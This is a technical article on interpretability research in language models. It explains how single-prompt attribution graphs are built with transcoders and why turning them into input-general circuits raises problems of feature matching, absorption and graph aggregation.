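# From single-prompt attribution graphs to circuits that hold across inputs

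## How an attribution graph is built and why it covers only one prompt

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to produce one output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are units of internal activity that often have a describable meaning, such as "Texas" or "say the name of a capital". Its edges show how much each node contributed to later ones. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Other groups soon rebuilt the method with open tools. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several laboratories counted more than 7,000 graphs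 on the public website Neuronpedia.

Attribution graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute. Many researchers in the field want to find input-general circuits, which are sets of components and connections that do the same job over a stated range of inputs. An attribution graph covers only one prompt because of the way researchers build it.

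### The parts of the model

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or word fragments) and carries a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much each position takes from itself and from earlier positions, and uses a fixed matrix to transform the information it moves. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use many neurons to process the information at each position separately.

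Single neurons make poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual account is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and reuses each neuron for many concepts.

Transcoders are a way around the problem. A transcoder is a second, much wider network that learns to imitate an MLP layer. It receives the same input and has to reproduce the same output, while a constraint on its activity keeps nearly all of its units at zero on any given token. Those units are the features. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write the computation for an MLP input **h** as

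$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = W_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

where **z** lists the activations of all the features and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}'$ is the imitation of the MLP's output. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{enc}$), which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{dec}$), which it writes back into the residual stream. The transcoders in their study, made for the open Qwen-3 models, have 163,840 features each. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active and at the output tokens it promotes.

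A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, goes a step further. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but writes to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. One CLT feature can replace a chain of near-duplicates. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made only of Copenhagen features when they used ordinary per-layer transcoders. The CLT collapsed this chain into features at layer 1. The shape of a graph therefore depends on the dictionary as well as on the model and the prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits without transcoders, directly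 on MLP neurons.

### From a prompt to a graph

Replacing every MLP layer with transcoder features produces a replacement model. It is a rough copy of the original, and small errors at early layers compound at later ones. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Its replacement model had the same top next-token prediction as the original on half of a varied set of test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original's confidence was above 80%.

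For a fixed prompt, researchers can do much better by building a *local* replacement model. In the standard example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

To build the graph, researchers first run the original model on the prompt. At each layer and token position, the transcoder's output differs from the true MLP output by some vector. The method adds this vector, called the error term, back as a constant. The copy's activations and output then match the original's exactly, but only for the Dallas prompt, since any other prompt would need different corrections. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function around one point and diverges further away.

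The method next freezes the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, which rescale the residual stream before it enters a layer, at the values they had on the Dallas prompt. Both depend nonlinearly on the input. Once they are held constant, the steps between one feature and the next are linear, consisting of addition along the residual stream and multiplication by fixed matrices. The only remaining nonlinearity is inside each feature, which stays at zero until its input passes a threshold.

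Because of this linearity, an edge has an exact meaning. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*, the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The connection strength is a sum over all the routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Along each step of a route, the signal either continues unchanged in the residual stream or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's fixed matrix and by the frozen attention weight between the two positions. A backward pass through the frozen model yields all the edges into one target at once.

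In a made-up example, a "Dallas" feature has activation 6 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has strength 0.5, so the edge is 6 × 0.5 = 3. If the activation is 2 on another prompt and the strength stays the same, the edge is 1. The strength may also change, because any route through an attention head includes an attention weight that depends on the prompt.

The finished graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms, and the most likely output tokens. A feature gets a separate node at every position where it is active. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input before the threshold, so the graph fully accounts for each feature's activity, given everything the method froze. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show where they came from.

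### Supernodes

Even a short prompt produces a graph with too many nodes to read one by one. In the largest CLT for Haiku, which has 30 million features, an average of 235 features are active on each token, so a ten-token prompt has more than two thousand feature nodes. Many of these nodes do nearly the same thing, so analysts group nodes that play a similar role on the prompt into a supernode and treat it as a single node.

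In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues formed supernodes labeled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", among others. In the simplified diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas" and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin". A shortcut from Dallas toward Austin runs alongside this two-step path. According to the multi-laboratory review, the much smaller open model Gemma-2-2B also has both the intermediate Texas step and the shortcuts.

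A graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it with interventions, which change activations in the original model. The results of two such tests by Lindsey and colleagues fit the diagram. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave completions that were not capitals.

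Grouping features is a judgment about one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. They belong together here because all that matters for this prompt is that the word starts with D. On a prompt about digital cameras, there might be no reason to merge them. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

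Their diagrams also leave out parts that they call "boring" but necessary, such as the features for "this is a math problem" when the prompt is a sum. This is sensible when the goal is to explain one answer, but it makes recurring mechanisms harder to find, because the features an analyst drops as background are likely to be ones that many prompts share.

### What pruning leaves visible

Before anyone draws supernodes, a program prunes the graph. A raw graph can have millions of edges, most of them negligible. The pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues first takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If *A* now stands for the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other one, along paths of any length, is

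$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output tokens and keeps just enough of the top-ranked ones to account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. It then does the same for the edges, with a default of 98%. A typical pruned graph has about a tenth of the original nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

How much a reader sees depends heavily on the chosen share. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph of one acronym prompt at four settings:

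| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph, with pruned nodes counted as errors. Moving the pruning threshold from 0.95 to the default removes 181 of 236 nodes and lowers the score by 0.17. That loss is worth accepting if the goal is a readable graph, but no principle determines how much to prune. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand and call them "arbitrary". The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) has the same defaults, and its documentation adds a cap of 7,500 feature nodes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) keeps the 80% threshold for nodes but uses a lower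 one, 95%, for edges.

The cutoff matters even more when a researcher compares two graphs. Because the threshold applies to a running total, whether a node is kept depends on all the other nodes in the graph. A feature could have the same activation and outgoing edges on two prompts and still appear in only one of the pruned graphs, because the other prompt activated a few stronger features. A feature's absence from a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use it.

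### What belongs to the prompt alone

Very little in a finished graph would carry over unchanged to another input. The following parts all come from the one prompt:

- The set of features. Only active features get nodes, so a feature that mattered by staying silent is missing. Haiku has "can't answer" features, for example, that the name of a well-known person suppresses. Ameisen and colleagues identified them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".
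- The activation strengths. Each edge from a feature contains the factor $a_s$, so edge sizes change even when two prompts activate the same features.
- The attention patterns. The graph includes the information that heads moved and omits the reason they moved it. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because that name followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. The graph shows only that an earlier "Sally" led to the output "Sally".
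- The normalization denominators, which scale every connection by an amount that depends on the text.
- The error terms. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the model's refusal came from.
- The output tokens and the pruning, since the program measures influence on the likely next tokens of this prompt.
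- The supernodes, which an analyst draws according to what matters in this text.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since described a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and include the result in the graph, and Neuronpedia now offers graphs with a form of attention tracing. These additions make the account of a prompt more complete, but they still explain only the attention patterns that occurred on that prompt.

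The encoder vectors, decoder vectors and attention-head matrices stay the same on every input, and researchers can compute connection strengths called virtual weights from them without running a prompt. An attribution graph combines these constants with everything in the list above.

A test by Ameisen and colleagues suggests how much the first item on the list can vary. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features that covered some of the prompts, and features in larger CLTs tended to be narrower. The sample is small, but it shows that two prompts can have the same output, and perhaps the same mechanism at some coarser level, while their graphs contain different nodes.

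### Execution traces and algorithms

The multi-laboratory review argues that attribution graphs are "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. In programming, an execution trace records the instructions a program carried out on one run and the values it handled. A trace of a program adding 57 and 39 includes the step that carries a one into the tens column, but it does not show what the program does when there is nothing to carry. Similarly, an attribution graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but cannot directly show how it computes *x* + *y*. The Dallas graph shows how the model arrived at Austin, not how it stores facts in general.

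One of the review's cases shows how narrow a trace can be. Researchers at the company Goodfire studied how the small model GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer is a number above 11. One feature in the graph is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. It suppresses smaller numbers and promotes larger ones. This feature helps explain the model's answer for 1711, but it would presumably be inactive for 1764, where the model would have to rely on other features. Someone who read only the graph for 1711 could not tell whether the model has one general rule for "greater than" or several rules that each cover a narrow range of years.

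Ameisen and colleagues describe the goal of circuit research as an object whose units and connections are interpretable and valid everywhere, and they acknowledge that their own graphs are valid only locally.

With an input-general circuit, a researcher could predict what the model will do on a prompt nobody has run. For example, a researcher with such a circuit for state capitals should be able to predict what happens with a city the model barely knows, or one whose name occurs in two states, and say where the circuit stops applying. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests for this generality by assembling a circuit for a task from one set of prompts and measuring the effect of removing components on a separate set. An engineer could also use a general circuit to predict what else will change after an edit to the model, which isn't possible from one trace.

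Lindsey and colleagues also built a graph for the Dallas sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had an analogous structure, with "California" and "say Sacramento" in the matching places. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The later part of the mechanism therefore works with at least one other state as its input, which the original graph alone could not establish. Swaps needed a stronger intervention when the inserted features did not represent a U.S. state, so the mechanism may fit such inputs less well.

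Hanna and Ameisen's study shows what can go wrong without that extra work. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an" because the next noun is "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, the graph for this sentence contains "accountant" features that lead, through other features, to "an", which suggests that the model chooses its article by planning the noun. The researchers then wrote a rule to find such planning features automatically across a dataset of 458 nouns, and set those features to zero. Performance fell on the nouns that take "an" but barely changed on those that take "a", which is the more common article and probably the model's default. The conclusion from the single graph was right for the first group of nouns and mostly wrong for the second, a difference the graph did not show.

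Making more graphs is no longer the bottleneck, but someone still has to work out what they have in common. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to label and rate the graphs of 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. Humans then reviewed ten of them and found two interesting. The review notes that researchers often discovered general algorithms, such as the trigonometric method that some believe models use for addition, by studying many related prompts together. It lists merging attribution graphs among its open questions.

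Some researchers doubt that merging graphs would be enough. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that transcoders compute with functions that differ in form from the original network's. They think this makes it hard to use a transcoder-based account to predict how the model will behave on a different kind of text, and they propose decomposing the model's parameters instead. If they are right, a merged graph could summarize the studied prompts well and still fail on new ones.

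Merging graphs is also difficult in practice because their nodes do not line up automatically. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools graphs over several phrasings of the same fact. The same word sits at a different position in each phrasing, so a node defined by feature and position has no counterpart in the next graph. *Circuit-Diff* therefore drops the positions and tracks features alone.

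## What it means for two prompts to share a circuit

Haiku's attribution graphs for the Dallas prompt and its Oakland variant have the same shape, but one has "Texas" features where the other has "California" features. Whether the two prompts share a circuit depends on what has to be the same. A circuit can recur in at least five senses, and evidence that it recurs in one sense often doesn't show that it recurs in another.

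### Five senses of recurrence

- Feature recurrence: the same features are active and influence the output on both prompts.
- Edge recurrence: the same pairs of features are connected in both graphs. A stricter version also requires the edges to have the same sign or a similar size.
- Causal recurrence: the same intervention on the same parts has the same effect on both prompts.
- Functional recurrence: the model computes the same higher-level variable on both prompts, such as the state a city is in, and uses it in the same way, whichever features carry the value.
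- Weight recurrence: the model uses the same fixed weights to get from one step to the next.

The Dallas and Oakland graphs have different state features, so feature recurrence is only partial. Functional recurrence has better support, because Haiku answered "Sacramento" when researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones.

A researcher can check feature and edge recurrence by comparing two graphs. Causal recurrence requires interventions in the original model, and functional recurrence also requires a hypothesis about what the shared variable is. That hypothesis has to be fairly specific, because at a high enough level all prompts share the variable "next token", which explains nothing. A model's weights are the same on every input, so weight recurrence is trivial unless "uses" has a definite meaning. A reasonable definition is that a prompt uses a connection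 when the source feature is active and its contribution over that connection helps activate the target.

Testing whether a circuit recurs causally also requires comparable interventions on the two prompts. In the acronym graph of Ameisen and colleagues, the supernode "say \_A" contains one feature and "say D\_" contains six. Reversing the sign of the "say \_A" feature had a minor effect on the output, while multiplying its activation by −5 had a visible one. For each supernode, the researchers also picked the range of layers in which suppression had the largest effect. If an intervention affects two prompts differently, the cause may be the number of features in the supernode or the choice of layers.

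Two prompts can have the same active features and still respond differently to the same intervention. Suppose features S and R both feed a feature T with connection strength 1, and T is active only when its input exceeds 2.

| | Activation of S | Activation of R | Input to T | Input to T without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 (T is silent) |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 (T stays active) |

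Features R, S and T are active on both prompts, and the edge from S to T is 3 on both. But removing S turns T off only on prompt 1, because on prompt 2 R is strong enough to keep T on by itself. The same features can therefore be active on two prompts, with an identical edge between them, without having the same causal effect.

Functional recurrence can also occur without feature recurrence. The sums 36 + 59 and 27 + 48 both end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from "6 + 9" features and from "7 + 8" features. The two sums therefore reach the same variable, the last digit of the answer, through different features.

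There is a mathematical reason for such narrow features. A feature that reads two numbers directly adds up a contribution *u* from the first and a contribution *v* from the second, and it is active when the total exceeds a threshold θ. If it is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, then

$$[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] > 2\theta$$

The same four terms also make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must also exceed θ. Therefore, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step without also responding to a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs intermediate steps, which appear in a transcoder as "lookup table" features for particular combinations of numbers.

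A transcoder may also make a computation look more fragmented than it is. The multi-laboratory review by Lindsey and colleagues notes that the training objective preserves information but not geometry. Other researchers have found evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, while attribution graphs of addition show lookup features. If the helix account is right, a model uses the same algorithm for many sums whose graphs share few features.

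### A range and a quantifier

A claim that a circuit is general should specify which inputs it covers and how consistently it holds across them. "The model uses this circuit for addition" could mean that it does so on all sums of two numbers below 100, on most of them, or on average. One of these claims can be true when another is false. If removing a component lowers the probability of the right answer by 40 percentage points on half of the prompts and has no effect on the rest, the average drop is 20 points, but no prompt has a drop of that size. If the effect is +30 points on one half and −30 on the other, the average is zero, even though removing the component changes the probability on every prompt.

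The planning features in Qwen-3 models are a real case of the first kind, since they mattered for "an" but barely for "a". Any average over nouns that take "an" and nouns that take "a" depends on how many of each the dataset contains.

"All" is usually too strict for features with thresholds, because one prompt that leaves a feature just below its threshold would refute the claim. "Most" is more useful, provided the researcher states the proportion and how they sampled the prompts.

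### Matching positions

To apply any of these definitions, a researcher has to decide which node in one graph counts as the same node in another. A node in an attribution graph is a feature at a token position, and either the feature or the position can fail to match.

The simplest solution for positions is to ignore them, as *Circuit-Diff* does when it pools graphs over several phrasings of a fact. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured what this can cost. They worked with circuits made of larger parts, such as attention heads, and scored each edge by estimating how much the output would change if the edge carried its value from a different prompt. Most automatic methods add up these scores over all positions, which can go wrong in two ways:

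- Scores with opposite signs cancel. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another gets a total of 5 and may drop out of the circuit.
- Small scores accumulate. An edge that scores 5 at each of thirty positions gets 150 and outranks an edge that scores 100 at the one position where it matters.

The researchers tested both effects in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between a ranking that allows cancellation and one that does not, compared with 3.9% between different samples of the data ranked by the same method. For accumulation, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. The same errors can occur in attribution graphs, because their edges also have signs and positions.

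Keeping token positions is easy if all prompts come from one template and have the same number of tokens. Some tools still depend on this. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, forces the two prompts in each contrasting pair to have equal token counts because its edge-scoring methods subtract activations position by position.

For less regular text, Haklay and colleagues propose a schema, which divides every prompt into labeled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" could be the span "Subject". In another prompt the two words "Black Plague" fill the same span. Each span then acts as a single position in an abstract graph. The score of an abstract edge *e* is

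$$\bar{s}(e) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a \in E_i(e)} s_i(a)$$

where *N* is the number of prompts, $E_i(e)$ contains all the edges of prompt *i* that run between the two spans, and $s_i(a)$ is the score of an ordinary edge *a* on that prompt. The formula adds up scores within a prompt and then averages over prompts, so it supports claims with the quantifier "on average". Scores can still cancel inside a span or between prompts.

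Circuits that distinguish positions needed far fewer edges than the older kind to match the full model's answers about as well. On the "greater than" task, where the model completes a year, they needed orders of magnitude fewer. The results also depend on the schema, which divides the prompt into spans. A language model that wrote a schema from the text alone put all four digits of the first year into one span. When the researchers also told it which tokens most influenced the output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human-designed schema did, and the smaller circuits became more accurate. A good schema thus depends partly on how the model under study processes the text, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

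Schemas also require spans to appear in the same order in every prompt, because information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones. "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "From 1453 the war lasted until 14" would need separate abstract graphs, even if the model completes both in the same way.

### When features split, merge or go silent

The other half of a node, the feature, comes from a learned dictionary, which may divide up concepts in a way that hides what two prompts have in common. Most of the evidence for this comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which resemble transcoders but learn to reproduce their input instead of an MLP layer's output. The problem arises because both must keep few features active.

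In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. Instead of a feature for punctuation marks, it may have separate features for commas, periods and question marks. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". A prompt about "lions" and one about "London" would then share no first-letter feature. This case is fairly harmless, since a researcher who notices both features can treat them as one.

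To detect splits, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the *k* most useful features for a concept. They counted a split when adding one more feature raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. The method works only for concepts that someone has already labeled.

Feature composition causes a similar problem. A dictionary may have one feature for "red triangle" and another for "red square" but none for "red", because, as *Tree SAE* (2026) points out, a composite feature can give the same reconstruction with fewer active features. A prompt about a red triangle and one about a red square then share no color feature.

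Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature fails to activate on certain inputs where it should, because a more specific feature represents the same information there. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that activates on most words starting with "S" but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word activates instead.

They then tested which of the two features the model relies on. The decoder vector of the "short" feature has a small component in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as the general feature's. But the "short" feature's activation on this word is about five times as large as the general feature's usual activation, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Setting the "short" feature to zero strongly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. When the researchers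 removed the "starts with S" component from the feature and then repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The variable "first letter is S" is therefore present on "short" as on other S-words, and the model uses it, even though the feature that usually carries it is inactive.

Absorption follows from the training objective. Whenever the word "short" occurs, "starts with S" is also true, so representing both facts normally takes two active features. If the SAE adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and keeps the general feature off, it needs only one active feature and loses no accuracy. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it learned a version of the more general feature that switched off whenever the specific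 one was active.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure used probably undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several features absorb the general feature together and cases where the general feature still fires weakly.

Treating the two features as one works less well here than it does for splits. The "short" feature also represents the word's meaning, so grouping it with the general S feature would make sense for spelling prompts but be misleading for prompts about height.

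How a dictionary divides up a concept also depends on how strongly its training penalizes active features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work this out for a simple case. They use "absorption" for the reverse process, in which a shared parent direction, such as "fruit", replaces child features such as "apple" and "pear". Suppose *k* children are active at once, and each consists of the parent direction plus a part of its own with length α. Every active feature costs λ. Encoding each child separately costs λ*k* and leaves no error. Encoding only the parent costs λ for one feature plus an error of α²*k*. The parent is the cheaper choice when

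$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 for two active children and 0.625 for five. SAEs trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionary kept the parent alongside parts of the children. Real data is much messier, but the calculation shows how two researchers who train dictionaries on the same model with different penalties could disagree about whether "the same feature" is active on two prompts. A report that a feature does or doesn't recur should therefore name the dictionary.

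### The "Digital" and "during" cases

Two cases from Ameisen and colleagues show how much the answer depends on the definition. In the first, the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", they merged three features for the word "Digital" because only its initial D matters. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so merging them loses nothing on this prompt.

The grouping should also hold on other prompts where the model needs the first letter of "digital", such as "The Institute of Digital Medicine (I". Feature recurrence could partly fail, because a name written in capitals might activate only one of the three features, but the group would still be usable if it counted as present whenever any member was active. The edges are less certain to hold, because they run through attention heads that move information from "Digital" to the end of the prompt and would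 vanish if those heads attended to something else.

On the prompt "The National Defense Analytics Group (N", the "Digital" features would presumably be inactive, while the later "say D\_" features might well be active. To get a circuit for acronyms in general, a researcher would have to group "Digital" and "Defense" together by their first letter, but that group would be useless on a prompt about digital cameras.

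These are predictions. The researchers tested the grouping on the original prompt, where suppressing the "Digital" features weakened the "say D\_" features as expected. This supports the grouping for that prompt, but it is still unknown which other prompts the features act as a unit on.

In the second case, no feature was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", so feature recurrence fails for this set if it requires a feature to be active on all prompts. The result is much less decisive if recurrence requires only most prompts. A feature active on 80% of all "during" prompts would have a 0.8¹², or about 7%, chance of being active on twelve random ones, so the test could easily miss a fairly general feature.

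The twelve prompts might still share a circuit in the functional sense. The model may have a single "say 'during'" variable that the dictionary has split into many features, or it may have separate mechanisms for different contexts, such as wars, meals and meetings, that happen to produce the same word. Ameisen and colleagues consider it possible that each feature stands for a distinct context. The shared output is consistent with both accounts. A similar question arises for rhymes. To rhyme with "bent", models appear to use features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as "-ent". In their review, Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split a single rule into several features.

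Merging all the "during" features into a supernode wouldn't show that the twelve prompts share a circuit, because a large enough group of features will cover any twelve prompts. The group has to support new predictions, for example that its members can replace one another in interventions, or that at least one of them is active on new "during" prompts. The automatic grouping methods discussed later try to find such groups from the features' behavior.

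The features also became more specific as the dictionary grew, which suggests that at least part of the fragmentation comes from the dictionary. A smaller dictionary might contain a more general "during" feature, but it would capture less of the model's computation. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that when an SAE has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, it mixes part of one into the feature for the other. This hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, and some remained even at the largest width they tested, 65,536 features. A feature in a small dictionary may therefore recur on many prompts because it blends correlated concepts.

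### Hierarchical dictionaries

A hierarchical dictionary contains general and specific features together, so that a researcher can compare prompts at either level. The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the input on their own, as do the first 6,144, and so on through five nested sets. Apart from an auxiliary term, the training loss is

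$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of set sizes.

A small model trained on children's stories shows why this helps. In an ordinary SAE with 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". With 1,000 features, the SAE had a separate "Lily" feature, and the general one no longer responded to that name. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smaller sets of features must reconstruct "Lily" without the specific features that come later in the list. Training therefore favors a general feature that still responds to "Lily", and in this case it did respond.

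On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 features active per token on average, the improvement was large:

| | Matryoshka SAE | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Reconstruction was slightly worse, and training took about 50% longer. But for spelling, at least, the change brings feature recurrence much closer to functional recurrence, because one feature now covers most of the words that share a first letter.

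The method does not remove every distortion. The innermost sets act as small SAEs, so they suffer more from hedging. The hedging study found that reweighting the nested losses gives a better balance but leaves some of both problems. The general features may also differ between dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same useful features return in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

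A hierarchy also has to behave like one on individual inputs. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, list requirements for this and test several designs on visual data. One requirement is that an active child should imply an active parent. For a parent *p* and a child *c*, they measure

$$P(p \text{ is active} \mid c \text{ is active})$$

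A value near 1 would let a researcher match two prompts by their parent feature even when different children are active. The parent's activation must also rise with that of its children. If it falls instead, the parent weakens but stays active, which the researchers call soft absorption. They found that both forms of absorption systematically damage the hierarchies that current methods produce. In an attribution graph, the same features would still recur under soft absorption, but the edges would be distorted because each edge is proportional to the activation of its source. A weakened parent could even fall below the pruning cutoff on one prompt and stay above it on another.

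These studies examine SAEs, mostly one layer at a time, but a circuit needs features that match across layers. Suitable transcoders now exist for open models. Google DeepMind (2025) used Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2, its release of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. A researcher could use these transcoders to repeat the "during" test and see whether a general feature covers most of the prompts.

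Finding that feature would not show that it affects the model's output. Zhang and colleagues added parent directions, such as the one for a family of related nouns, to the residual stream of the small model Pythia-160m. This made the model favor the name of the parent category, but adding a child direction had the same median effect. The result supports a causal role for the family as a whole but does not single out the parent. If two prompts activate the same parent but different children, the model might be relying on the parent, the children or both.

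## Combining graphs by averaging, intersecting and counting

Once a researcher has matched the nodes of many attribution graphs, every graph becomes a set of weights on the same list of possible edges. Let $w_i(e)$ be the weight of edge *e* in the graph for prompt *i*, with zero meaning that the graph lacks the edge. For *N* prompts, two numbers summarize each edge:

$$f(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[w_i(e) \neq 0], \qquad \bar{w}(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(e)$$

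The first is the fraction of graphs that contain the edge, and the second is its mean weight. Most ways of combining graphs use one or the other:

- The union keeps every edge with $f(e) > 0$. It preserves rare mechanisms, but it grows with every added prompt and can contain paths that the model never used. If one prompt has the edge A→C and another has C→D, the union contains the path A→C→D.
- The intersection keeps only edges with $f(e) = 1$, so all its paths are present on every prompt. Like the search for a feature active on all twelve "during" prompts, it is very sensitive to misses.
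- A consensus threshold keeps edges with $f(e) \ge P$, for example those in at least half of the graphs. It tolerates misses but treats each edge separately. Four edges that each occur on 80% of prompts may form a chain that is complete on only 20% of them.
- The mean keeps the size and sign of the weights, which the other three discard. However, positive and negative weights can cancel, and the mean does not separate how often an edge occurs from how strong it is.

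The last problem arises because the mean weight equals $f(e)$ times the average weight on the prompts where the edge is present. A mean of 0.5 can come from a weight of 1 on half the prompts or a weight of 0.5 on all of them. Reporting the two factors separately avoids this ambiguity and takes almost no extra work.

### Two paths to the same feature

Suppose features A and B can both activate feature C. On 50 of 100 prompts, A→C has weight 1 and B→C is absent. On the other 50, B→C has weight 1 and A→C is absent. The model therefore has two alternative routes to C. The table compares this situation with two others that have the same averages.

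| | Alternatives: A on 50 prompts, B on the other 50 | Half strength: both on all 100, with weight 0.5 | Together: both on the same 50, with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight of each edge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Union | both edges | both edges | both edges |
| Intersection | empty | both edges | empty |
| Prompts with each edge | 50 | 100 | 50 |
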